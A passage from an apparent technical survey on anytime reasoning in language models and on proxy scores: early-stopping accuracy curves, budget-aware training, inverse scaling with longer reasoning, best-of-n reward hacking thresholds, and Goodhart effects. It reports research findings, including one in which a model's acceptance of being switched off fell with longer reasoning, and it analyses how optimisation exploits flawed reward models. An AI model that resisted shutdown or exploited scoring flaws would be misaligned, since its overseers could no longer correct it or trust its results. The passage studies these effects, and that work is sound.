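Another method combines each module with the modules that feed it, treats the result as a single module, and repeats. The work grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Zilberstein showed that this method gives the best division of time under three conditions: no two modules share an intermediate result, better input always leads to better output, and no module has more than a fixed number of inputs.

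The method fails when modules share a result, because time spent on that result helps every module that uses it. If a robot cleans up a camera image once, then uses it both to find obstacles and to read signs, it can't choose the cleaning time for one task without affecting the other. Zilberstein's methods for such systems are efficient but don't guarantee the best division of time.

Because the division of time among the modules depends on the total time, the combined system is a contract algorithm, even if every module is interruptible. Running it repeatedly, with double the time budget on each run, makes it interruptible, with the usual increase in running time.

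### What the profile measures

All these controllers assume that the quality measured in the profile is what the user cares about. In Grass and Zilberstein's system, the user supplies one function that generates sample problems and another that scores the output, and the software builds the profile from those. For the sorting module, they score a list by the percentage of entries in the right order relative to the previous entry.

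Suppose a list of 200 jobs has all the afternoon jobs in order, followed by all the morning jobs in order. Only one of the 199 neighbouring pairs is out of order, so the list scores 99.5%. But the second module would fill the afternoon and then reject every morning job, because each one starts before the last chosen job ends. If the jobs arrive in this order, a controller that relies on the score will stop sorting at once because the score can barely improve, and the morning will be left empty.

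A proxy score can also make a controller run for too long. If only half of each gain in score is a gain in true quality, the best stopping time in the smooth example is 1.61 minutes, but a controller using the score still runs for 2.30 minutes. This lowers true net utility only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.22. The loss can be much larger if true quality starts to fall beyond some budget, called the hacking threshold, because the profile of a score that keeps rising doesn't show where that threshold is.

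## Language models as anytime reasoners

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain can run to thousands of tokens, and a user may want an answer before it ends to save time or money. To measure how accurate the model is when stopped early, researchers cut the reasoning after *b* tokens, add a short prompt for a final answer, and grade the result. Repeating this over many questions at several values of *b* gives a curve of accuracy against budget, which is a performance profile like the ones Boddy and Dean measured for their courier.

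The added text can be simple. Qi, Liu and colleagues (*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, 2025) insert an ellipsis and a marker that ends the reasoning, then allow 128 tokens for the answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (*Thinking Past the Answer*, 2026) cut the reasoning at every line break and add the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." Either text lets the model answer from any cut, which makes it interruptible.

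However, like the conveyor-belt robot, it usually has no reliable score for its interim answers, so it has no true incumbent. If a model would answer 204 after 600 tokens and 210 after 800, the newer answer replaces the older one even if it is worse, so a longer chain can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Right answers lost along the way

An average curve can hide these losses because it shows only the questions gained minus the questions lost. Caldarella and colleagues count the losses in models that reason about images and text. One of these models, VL-Rethinker, correctly answered 82.4% of a set of questions about diagrams with no reasoning and 83.6% with its full reasoning, which looks like a plateau. But on 7.1% of the questions, its final answer was wrong even though it would have answered correctly had its reasoning been cut short at some earlier point. Reasoning doubled another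 model's accuracy on a set of visual maths problems, from 26.2% to 52.8%, but that model, R1-VL, still lost a right answer on 15.7% of them.

Stopping each chain at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by exactly those percentages, but doing so requires the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues tried early-stopping methods that don't use the key. These methods cut redundant reasoning by up to half but didn't reduce these losses.

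The losses also overstate how much the models knew. A model that made a new guess at each of ten cuts on a four-option question would give the right answer at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more losses on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, but they found losses on 11% of the multiple-choice questions and 24% of the open ones. This is good evidence against pure guessing, although the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

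### The Anytime Index

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) measured curves for seven models on three tasks. The tasks are trip planning, scored by the share of constraints the plan satisfies, such as the number of days in each city; AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems; and GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. The researchers cut off the reasoning at 100-token intervals, from 100 to 800 tokens for trips and from 200 to 1,600 for maths and science.

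To summarise a curve in one number, they define the Anytime Index as

Σₜ ½(*Q*∗ₜ + *Q*∗ₜ₊₁)(*b*ₜ₊₁ − *b*ₜ) / ((*b*_T − *b*₁) · *Q*_max),

where *b*₁ to *b*_T are the budgets, *Q*∗ₜ is the best score at any budget up to *b*ₜ, and *Q*_max is the highest achievable score. The sum is the area under the curve of best scores so far, and the division puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that reaches a good score early gets a higher index than one that reaches the same score late.

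Suppose a model scores 40% at 200 tokens, 60% at 400 and 30% at 600, and *Q*_max is 100%. The best scores so far are 40%, 60% and 60%, so the index is 0.55. The area under the actual scores would be 0.475. A second model that scored 40%, 60% and 60% would have the same index as the first, although it would be right twice as often at 600 tokens.

When a search scores its own answers, the running maximum is the score of the answer the user gets. Here the scores come from grading against the correct answers, which the model doesn't have. The index is computed from a running-maximum curve, which cannot fall even where the model's accuracy does.

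Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy at the largest budget and average accuracy across all budgets. If the average is higher, the model was more accurate at some smaller budget than at the largest. The table gives both figures for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

| Model | AIME, largest budget | AIME, average | GPQA, largest budget | GPQA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 24.0% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
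| Grok-3-mini | 80.6% | 75.2% | 99.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 32.0% | 43.9% | 44.3% | 51.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 16.5% | 22.7% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.1% | 23.6% | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 4.3% | 50.9% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.9% | 52.8% | 53.0% |

Both Grok models were more accurate at the largest budget than on average. Both GPT-oss models, Llama-3.3 and GPT-4.1 lost accuracy at some point as the budget grew on both tasks. GPT-oss-120B's index on AIME is still 54.4 (multiplied by 100), well above both its average and its final accuracy. The exact figures deserve some caution because AIME has few questions and Grok-3-mini's lead of almost 30 points over the larger Grok-3 on GPQA is surprising.

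The running maximum can also understate an improvement. Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that shows the model pairs of better and worse reasoning, cut at the same length. On GPQA, this prompt raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy at the largest budget from 28.4% to 60.7% and its average accuracy from 43.5% to 56.4%. The index rose only from 58.2 to 60.7, because its score for the ordinary prompt still counted accuracy that the model had reached earlier and then lost.

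A user could measure average quality at different budgets on sample questions and always stop near the peak, but any single answer may already have gotten worse by then. On the trip-planning task, GPT-4o did best at a medium budget and slightly worse at larger ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that accumulate and to revisions that break constraints an earlier plan had satisfied, so the best place to stop depends on the plan.

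### Training for good answers at every budget

Part of the difficulty may come from the cut itself. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards only the answer at the end of the whole chain, so a model gets no practice at answering from an unfinished argument. Qi and colleagues instead reward answers at several cuts. Their objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σⱼ *P*ⱼ · *r*(*x*, *z*≤*b*ⱼ),

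where *x* is the question, *z*≤*b*ⱼ is the first *b*ⱼ tokens of the reasoning, *r* is the chance of a right answer from those tokens, and *P*ⱼ is the weight on that budget. With equal weights on 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, this is the average accuracy at the four cuts.

The training also needs a rule for deciding which parts of a chain deserve credit. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Budget Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which Qi and colleagues introduce, gives each stretch between cuts its own credit. It adds up the weighted scores from the cut that ends the stretch onwards, which is the stretch's return, and subtracts a baseline. For stretch *j* of *m*, the baseline is

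((*j* − 1)/*m*) · *V*₁ + ((*m* − *j* + 1)/*m*) · *V*₂.

*V*₁ predicts the return from the attempt's own scores at earlier cuts, giving recent scores more weight. *V*₂ is the average return over the group of attempts for the same stretch. The baseline shifts towards *V*₁ as the chain gets longer, because the attempt's own scores then predict the return better than the group average does.

Suppose an attempt is wrong at the first two cuts and right at the last two, and half of the group is right at each cut. If *V*₁ halves the weight of a score for each step back, the credit is as follows:

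| Stretch (tokens) | Answer at the end | Return | Baseline | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2,000–4,000 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 4,000–6,000 | right | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 6,000–8,000 | right | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The stretch that reaches the right answer gets the most credit. If the last stretch had lost the right answer, its return would be 0 and its credit −0.14, so training discourages reasoning that loses a right answer.

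Qi and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on about 40,000 maths problems. They tested it on five maths benchmarks at 32 budgets of up to 8,000 tokens. They averaged the actual scores across budgets, without taking a running maximum.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average over 32 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
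| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| Their method, all weight on 8,000 tokens | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| Their method, equal weight on four budgets | 52.5% | 46.0% |

The method beats GRPO by 3.0 points on average over budgets. This lead is still 1.9 points when the reasoning is trained only on the answer at 8,000 tokens, due to the new baseline and to training the model separately to answer from unfinished reasoning. Spreading the weight over four budgets adds the other 1.1 points but lowers the result at the full budget by 0.2 points. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method improved accuracy averaged over the training budgets by up to about 5 points, but the results at the full budget were noisy.

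When Qi and colleagues added only the separate answer training to GRPO, average accuracy across the cuts rose significantly. A truncated-reasoning curve therefore measures both how well a model reasons and how well it answers from unfinished reasoning. Some of the low or falling scores in Zhang and colleagues' table may reflect trouble answering from unfinished reasoning.

Qi and colleagues' mathematical argument includes a monotone guarantee, but only for an ideal model. If the step that turns reasoning into an answer were perfect, more reasoning could never lower expected accuracy, because that step could always ignore the extra text. A real model would have to detect when the extra text is misleading, which is the same problem as choosing between 204 and 210. The training makes good interim answers more likely but doesn't solve that problem.

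In *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026) add a reward for each change between cuts. The reward is negative when extra tokens turn a right answer into a wrong one. They report up to 8.3% higher accuracy than Qi and colleagues' method at tight budgets. They also claim that their credit estimates vary less, but they assert the key inequality in their proof without deriving it.

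### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The experiments so far cut chains short, but Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made them longer. Whenever a model tried to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with the word "Wait" and let it continue. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on three maths benchmarks. Accuracy rose and then fell in every case. On grade-school problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980.

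They explain this with a simple model in which answers lie on a line, the model's answers follow a bell curve, and the score is another bell curve around the best answer. If *D* is the distance between the two centres and *S* is the sum of the two variances, the expected score is proportional to

*S*^(−1/2) · exp(−*D*²/(2*S*)).

This rises with *S* until *S* = *D*² and then falls. If the model's typical answer is wrong, more varied answers are at first more likely to include the right one, but too much variation makes that less likely. Ghosal and colleagues found that the smallest model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait" more times. They conclude that the early gains are an "illusion" and not better reasoning, but their measurements don't establish this. The results are also compatible with early tokens improving the reasoning and later ones adding only noise.

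Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning hurts performance. In some runs they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning. In others they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length and compared the shorter chains with the longer ones.

In one set of questions, someone has two items, such as an apple and an orange, and the model must say how many they have after reading irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but as its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the maths distractors and about 80% with the code. When Gema and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 for more reasoning, its accuracy stayed flat with the maths distractors and rose with the code. With five maths distractors,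 DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest chains to 30% on its longest, but it did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this, and with those examples most of the models' performance barely changed as they reasoned more. On logic-grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse when their chains of reasoning happened to be longer. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning on these puzzles, its accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length they tried.

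Comparing chains that naturally differ in length gives weaker evidence about the effect of length than setting the length does. A model may write more because it has already made a mistake, so a long chain may result from the error rather than cause it. The drops in Claude Opus 4's counting accuracy don't have this weakness, because they also appear when Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning.

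Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no correct answer. In a multiple-choice test of attitudes to being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the other safety tests that Gema and colleagues ran gave flat or noisy results.

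### Accuracy under a token limit

Raising a token limit, unlike forcing a model to continue, can help or hurt only the chains that the lower limit would have cut off. A chain that finishes after 3,000 tokens is the same whether the limit is 4,000 or 6,000.

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on AIME 2024 with the smallest model that Ghosal and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 14.8% with a limit of 2,000 tokens to 23.3% with 4,000, 25.7% with 6,000 and 28.9% with 10,000. Returns diminished, but accuracy did not fall. Ghosal and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy declined on the same benchmark, which suggests that the harm came from making the model continue past the point where it would have stopped.

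Wen and colleagues also trained a version that works like a contract algorithm. It gets its token limit in advance, and a marker after each eighth of the budget shows how much is left. On AIME this version scored 16.3% at 2,000 tokens and 28.9% at 10,000. Knowing the limit helped a little at the smaller budget and made no difference at the larger one. On an easier set of 500 maths problems, one partly trained version scored 86.0% with 6,000 tokens and 84.6% with 10,000. The difference is seven questions, each answered once, so it could easily be chance.

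There are also different ways to use the tokens within a fixed limit. Ghosal and colleagues got higher accuracy by dividing them among several independent chains and taking a vote. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a hard limit between generating new answers and comparing existing ones.

Results for newer models are sparse. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and average length on four maths benchmarks. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 69.6% with an average of 987 tokens, Claude-4.6-Sonnet 61.3% with 1,221, and Gemini-3.1-Pro 54.4% with 1,586. Two other models averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME 2025 and got every problem wrong, which suggests that a 2,048-token limit cut off their reasoning. Low scores in this comparison may therefore reflect unfinished reasoning rather than what the models can do with a higher limit.

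Zeng and colleagues also trained smaller models to leave out reasoning that contributes little. One with 8 billion parameters scored 61.9% using 6,252 tokens before this training and 68.3% using 2,313 after it. The original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME under a limit of 8,192, so some of the overall gain may come from finishing more answers within the limit.

This comparison has only one data point for each of the newer commercial models, so it cannot show whether their accuracy would rise, level off or fall with a larger budget. The declines that Zhang, Ghosal, Gema and their colleagues measured were all in models released in 2025 or earlier.

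## When the score is a proxy: which guarantees carry over

An anytime search's promises carry over to true quality almost intact if the score is never far wrong. Write *s*(*x*) for the proxy score of a candidate *x* and *q*(*x*) for its true quality, and suppose the two differ by at most ε on every candidate. If *a* is the incumbent at one point in the run and *b* is the incumbent later, then *s*(*b*) ≥ *s*(*a*), so

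*q*(*b*) ≥ *s*(*b*) − ε ≥ *s*(*a*) − ε ≥ *q*(*a*) − 2ε.

True quality therefore never falls more than 2ε below an earlier value. The loss doesn't build up over many replacements, because the bound comes from comparing *a* and *b* directly. The other guarantees also weaken by 2ε. If the search proves that the incumbent's score is within *G* of the highest possible score, its true quality is within *G* + 2ε of the best possible quality. A search that converges to the best score ends within 2ε of the best quality.

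A real loss can come close to the limit, as the van in traffic shows. Suppose the search predicts the time of each round trip by assuming 40 km/h throughout and adding 6 minutes for delays. This ranks the trips in the same order as distance does. It predicts 33, 30 and 27 minutes for the 18, 16 and 14 km trips, which really take 39, 24 and 33 minutes. Every prediction is off by 6 minutes, so the guarantee limits the loss to 12 minutes, and the last swap, from the 16 km trip to the 14 km trip, lost 9.

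But ε must bound the score's error on every candidate the search might return. If a reward model is accurate on nearly everything but gives the top score to one worthless answer, ε is as large as the whole scale and the guarantee is vacuous. A test suite that passes a single useless program has the same problem. A longer search is also more likely to find that candidate.

### Best-of-n and the top of the score range

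Best-of-*n* needs a weaker condition, at least on average. Let *m*(*u*) be the average true quality of the answers at proxy quantile *u*, so *m*(0.9) is the average quality of answers that outscore 90% of what the model produces. The winner's quantile has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true quality of the answer that best-of-*n* returns is

*f*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *m*(*u*) · *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*.

If *m* never falls as *u* rises, then *f* never falls as *n* rises. Adding one more candidate to the *n* already drawn either changes nothing or replaces the winner with an answer at a higher quantile, which is on average at least as good. This holds even if the score badly misjudges individual answers, as long as higher-scoring answers are no worse on average. A particular run can still replace a good answer with a bad one.

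As *n* grows, the winner's quantile approaches 1, so *f*(*n*) tends to *m*(1) if *m* is continuous there. The result of a long enough search therefore depends only on the quality of the highest-scoring answers, however rare they are.

Suppose that *m*(*u*) = *u* up to *u* = 0.95, and that the top 5% of answers by score are worthless because they exploit a flaw in the scoring. Then *f*(*n*) = 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ · *n*/(*n* + 1).

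| Samples (*n*) | Winner's expected score quantile | Chance that the winner is worthless | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.619 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 0.517 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.006 |

Quality peaks at four samples, which is the hacking threshold. From fourteen samples on, best-of-*n* does worse than taking the first answer. The guarantee that a larger budget does no worse therefore fails for quality, although it still holds for the expected score.

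Someone who tested this score on ordinary answers would probably have trusted it. If answers with the same score have the same quality, the correlation between score quantile and quality is 0.73. But correlation only shows that a second sample helps, since

*f*(2) − *f*(1) = ∫₀¹ *m*(*u*)(2*u* − 1) d*u* = 2 · Cov(*u*, *m*(*u*)).

Whether the hundredth sample helps depends on the top few percent of answers, which barely affect the correlation.

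### How many turning points?

In the example, true quality rises once and then falls. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that this is the most complicated pattern possible: as the strength of selection increases, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. That leaves four cases:

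- Quality improves steadily.
- Quality rises and then falls, which is reward hacking.
- Quality falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking".
- Quality declines from the start.

They assume that no two answers tie on score, that true quality is bounded, and that stronger selection multiplies the probability density by a factor that rises with the score. Best-of-*n* meets the last condition because going from *n*₁ to a larger *n*₂ samples multiplies the density at score quantile *u* by (*n*₂/*n*₁) · *u*^(*n*₂ − *n*₁), which rises with *u*.

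Khalaf and colleagues title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates it, because steady improvement is one of the four cases. They also state the theorem for any bounded true quality, and it is false in that generality. Let *m*(*u*) = *u* up to 0.9, 0 from there to 0.999, and 1 above that. The score then ranks worthless answers above better ones, but the top 0.1% of answers are excellent. Expected quality is 0.41 with one sample, 0.50 with three, 0.05 with fifty and 0.63 with a thousand, so it has two turning points.

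The gap is in how the proof uses a theorem of Samuel Karlin's. Karlin showed that averaging a function with weights of this kind cannot create extra changes of sign. His theorem requires the function to stay fixed while the weights change, but the function in the proof also changes with *n*. A narrower result does hold for best-of-*n*. Applied to *m*(*u*) − *c* for any constant *c*, Karlin's theorem implies that *f* crosses the level *c* no more often than *m* does. So if *m* has at most one turning point, *f* has at most one too.

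Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule that uses the slope of *m* at the two ends of the score range to distinguish the four cases. The slope at the top determines whether quality is rising or falling once *n* is large. The slope at the bottom is less useful because it determines the direction only as *n* tends to 0, and a search starts at *n* = 1. Suppose *m* rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the range and then falls steadily back to 0. The rule predicts a rise followed by a fall, but expected quality drops from 0.50 to 0.37 with the second sample. The covariance formula gives the right answer here.

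HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing *n*, searches for a single peak, so it could return the wrong value when there are two turning points.

### When the error is small on average

People can estimate a reward model's average error on the answers a language model usually gives, though nobody can check it on every possible answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what a small average error guarantees. Below, ε² is the average squared difference between score and true quality over single random answers from the language model.

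Selection magnifies this error. An answer can win only if it is among the *n* draws, so it is at most *n* times as likely to be the winner as to be a single random draw. The winner's average squared error is therefore at most *n*ε², and its average error at most ε√*n*. A reward model with a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be off on average by 0.1 for the winner among 100 answers and by 1, the whole scale, for the winner among 10,000.

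A small sample, on the other hand, may not contain a good answer. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-*n* with a better way of answering, called the comparison policy. The coverage coefficient *C* is the ratio of an answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the model being sampled, averaged over the policy's answers. If the comparison policy picks only from the best 1% of the model's answers and keeps their relative probabilities, each becomes 100 times as probable, so *C* = 100.

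With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that once *n* is at least some constant times *C* · log(1/ε), best-of-*n* falls short of the comparison policy by at most a constant times

*C* · log(1/ε)/*n* + √(*n*ε²).

The table sets the constant to 1, with *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| Samples (*n*) | Risk of missing good answers | Risk from scoring errors | Limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
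| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1,600 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Beyond a few hundred samples, the guarantee gets weaker. That alone doesn't prove that quality gets worse, since the true shortfall could be far below the limit. But Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which says that for any *n* above a small minimum, there is some model and reward model, with average error at most ε and modest *C*, for which the shortfall is at least about √(*n*ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

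The result implies that knowing only *C* and ε isn't enough to guarantee that a larger *n* is safe. The bad case can be different for each *n*, so a particular reward model doesn't necessarily keep getting worse as *n* grows.

Even with the best choice of *n*, the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-*n* falls only to around ε to the power 2/3, and for every *n* there is a case where it does no better than that. No method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ · √(*C*ε²), which shrinks in proportion to ε. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, *C* and logarithms, the two shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues' method, a form of pessimistic sampling, achieves the better rate, proportional to ε.

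Best-of-*n* can also come close to the limit under the stronger condition that no answer is more than *C*∞ times as probable under the comparison policy as under the model. The risk of missing good answers then falls exponentially, as exp(−*n*/*C*∞), so a much smaller sample is enough, with fewer chances for scoring errors. In every case, though, the user needs to know roughly how good the reward model and the coverage are on the particular request, and Huang and colleagues warn that this may be impossible in practice.

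### The optimizer's curse

A search that picks the highest score tends to pick an answer whose score is too high. This happens even when the scores are unbiased, meaning that each candidate's errors average out to zero. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and each score has an independent error from a standard normal distribution. The highest score will overstate the winner's quality by 2.5 on average. With 1,000 answers, it will overstate it by 3.2. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. Khalaf and colleagues relate it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value.

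The effect doesn't necessarily make the returned answer worse. Suppose quality also varies from answer to answer, with the same standard normal distribution as the error. An answer that scores *t* has an average quality of *t*/2, so *m* increases with *t* everywhere, and more samples always improve the returned answer on average. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true quality of about 1.8.

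Users can no longer read quality off the score. Someone who needed an answer of quality 3 would accept the winner and get less than they needed. A stopping rule that valued further search by the expected gain in score would double-count the benefit and run for too long. A suboptimality bound computed from the incumbent's uncorrected score can likewise be correct about the score and wrong about quality.

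Halving every score would correct the estimates here without changing which answer wins. But if the score is noisier for some answers than for others, the search may also choose the wrong answer. Suppose quality has a variance of 1. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5 if its error variance is 1, but only 0.3 if its error variance is 9. A search that uses only the score would pick an answer that scores 3.1 with an error variance of 9 over one that scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1, although the first answer's expected quality is about a fifth as high.

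### Heavy-tailed error

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, as with stock-market losses. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) ask what happens when a score's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

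In their model, the score is true quality plus an independent error, and the search keeps only answers that score above a threshold *t*. When both parts are normally distributed, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score usually combines good quality with a large positive error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error and ordinary quality. For tails that shrink like exp(−*x*ᶜ), the first case applies when *c* > 1 and the second when *c* < 1.

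Suppose quality is standard normal and the probability that the error exceeds *x* is *x*⁻³ for large *x*. Answers that score above *t* then have an average quality of about 3/*t*, which is 0.3 at *t* = 10 and 0.03 at *t* = 100. If the error were standard normal instead, the average at *t* = 10 would be just over 5.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalize this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail and the tail of quality is lighter by a large enough margin, the average quality of the selected answers tends to the average over all answers as the threshold *t* rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Both results also hold for best-of-*n*, because the winner's distribution is a weighted average of the distributions that threshold selection produces, with thresholds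 that rise with *n*. So with heavy-tailed error, a second sample helps, but the gain over a single sample tends to zero as *n* grows.

In this model, selection never does worse on average than one random answer, because better answers need less luck to pass any threshold. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post argued that "catastrophic" is the wrong word, since the search only ends up where it started. Thomas and Kwa replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model's complete loss of an earlier skill. They added that falling back to the base model's behavior would still be a bad outcome for methods meant to improve on it.

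The protection comes from the assumption that error and quality are independent, which is hard to justify. Another commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of an expert judging research proposals, whose opinion is normally a good guide to quality, but not if a proposal is written to manipulate its reader. The commenter doesn't expect the resulting error to behave like independent random noise.

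Even unbiased, light-tailed errors can remove the benefit if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a case where quality is standard normal and the score is exact for any answer more than one unit from average. Answers closer to average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. An exactly scored answer reaches a score of 10 only if its quality is ten standard deviations above average. An answer closer to average can reach 10 with an error of about five standard deviations, which is far more common, so nearly all the top scorers are of near-average quality.

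The limit of average quality is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the ordinary answers with quality closest to 1 need the least luck to score highly. Their point still holds, because average quality would grow without limit if the score were equally noisy for every answer. Making the score more accurate on the best answers has therefore made the search worse.

To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This is only indirect evidence about the errors, and sampling gives little information about texts too rare to turn up. Experiments with such reward models have still found quality falling, which Kwa and colleagues suspect is because error and quality are dependent.

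### How far selection moves the model

The usual formula for how far best-of-*n* moves answers from the model's ordinary output, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, follows from the winner's density. If no two answers tie, the divergence is

∫₀¹ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ · log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

because the average of log *u* under that density is −1/*n*. For a model with a finite set of possible answers, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula is only an upper limit. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at *n* = 100 and keeps growing. It is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at *n* = 100 is at most 0.02.

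The formula does not depend on the score. Best-of-100 moves the same distance whether the score is perfect or ranks worthless answers highest, so a small distance cannot by itself guarantee quality.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, usually with a penalty on the same divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

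Suppose the probability of a score above *x* is again *x*⁻³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average score, at a divergence of 0.013. Raising the probability of scores above 100,000 to one in ten thousand adds more, about 15, at a smaller divergence of 0.0024. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such small divergences, so the gain in score is almost all error.

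This proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow. Bounding the score rules the problem out but can distort the goal. For example, if a trading program's reward ignores everything beyond a cap, a ruinous loss carries no greater penalty than a loss at the cap.

The coverage coefficient, a different measure of distance, does limit the damage. Huang and colleagues use the fact that a policy's average scoring error is at most about √*C* · ε, where *C* is now that policy's own coverage coefficient. For best-of-*n*, a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that *C* is at most *n*²/(2*n* − 1), or roughly *n*/2. At *n* = 100, the average error is therefore at most about 7ε. This limit grows with the square root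 of *n*, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm, so a small divergence can accompany a large scoring error.

### Attributes the score leaves out

True quality can also collapse when the score has no random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a score that measures only some of the attributes people care about. It assumes that people want more of every attribute and that improving any attribute uses limited resources.

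Suppose a program has ten hours to spend on a report. The report's true quality is the hours spent on accuracy multiplied by the hours spent on clarity, but the score counts only accuracy. The program starts with two hours on each and six unused.

| Hours on accuracy (the score) | Hours on clarity | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

While there are unused hours, raising the score also raises quality. Once all the hours are used, the program can raise the score only by taking hours from clarity. The guarantees of steady improvement within a run and of convergence then fail for true quality, since the search converges to the report with the highest score, which has the lowest quality. Spending five hours on each would give the best quality, 25.

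A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post finds this result unsurprising, because the assumptions rule out changes that improve several attributes at once. Such changes are common in practice, and a search with many of them left may stop long before it has to sacrifice any attribute. The commenter is more interested in a second result, that people can reach a fairly good outcome if they optimize gradually and keep changing which attributes the score covers. In the example, a user who checked the report at eight hours of accuracy and two of clarity could change the score to measure clarity. Moving three hours from accuracy to clarity would then raise the quality from 16 to 25, and the user would have to step in again before the program moved a fourth.

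## Imperfect verifiers and the ceiling they set

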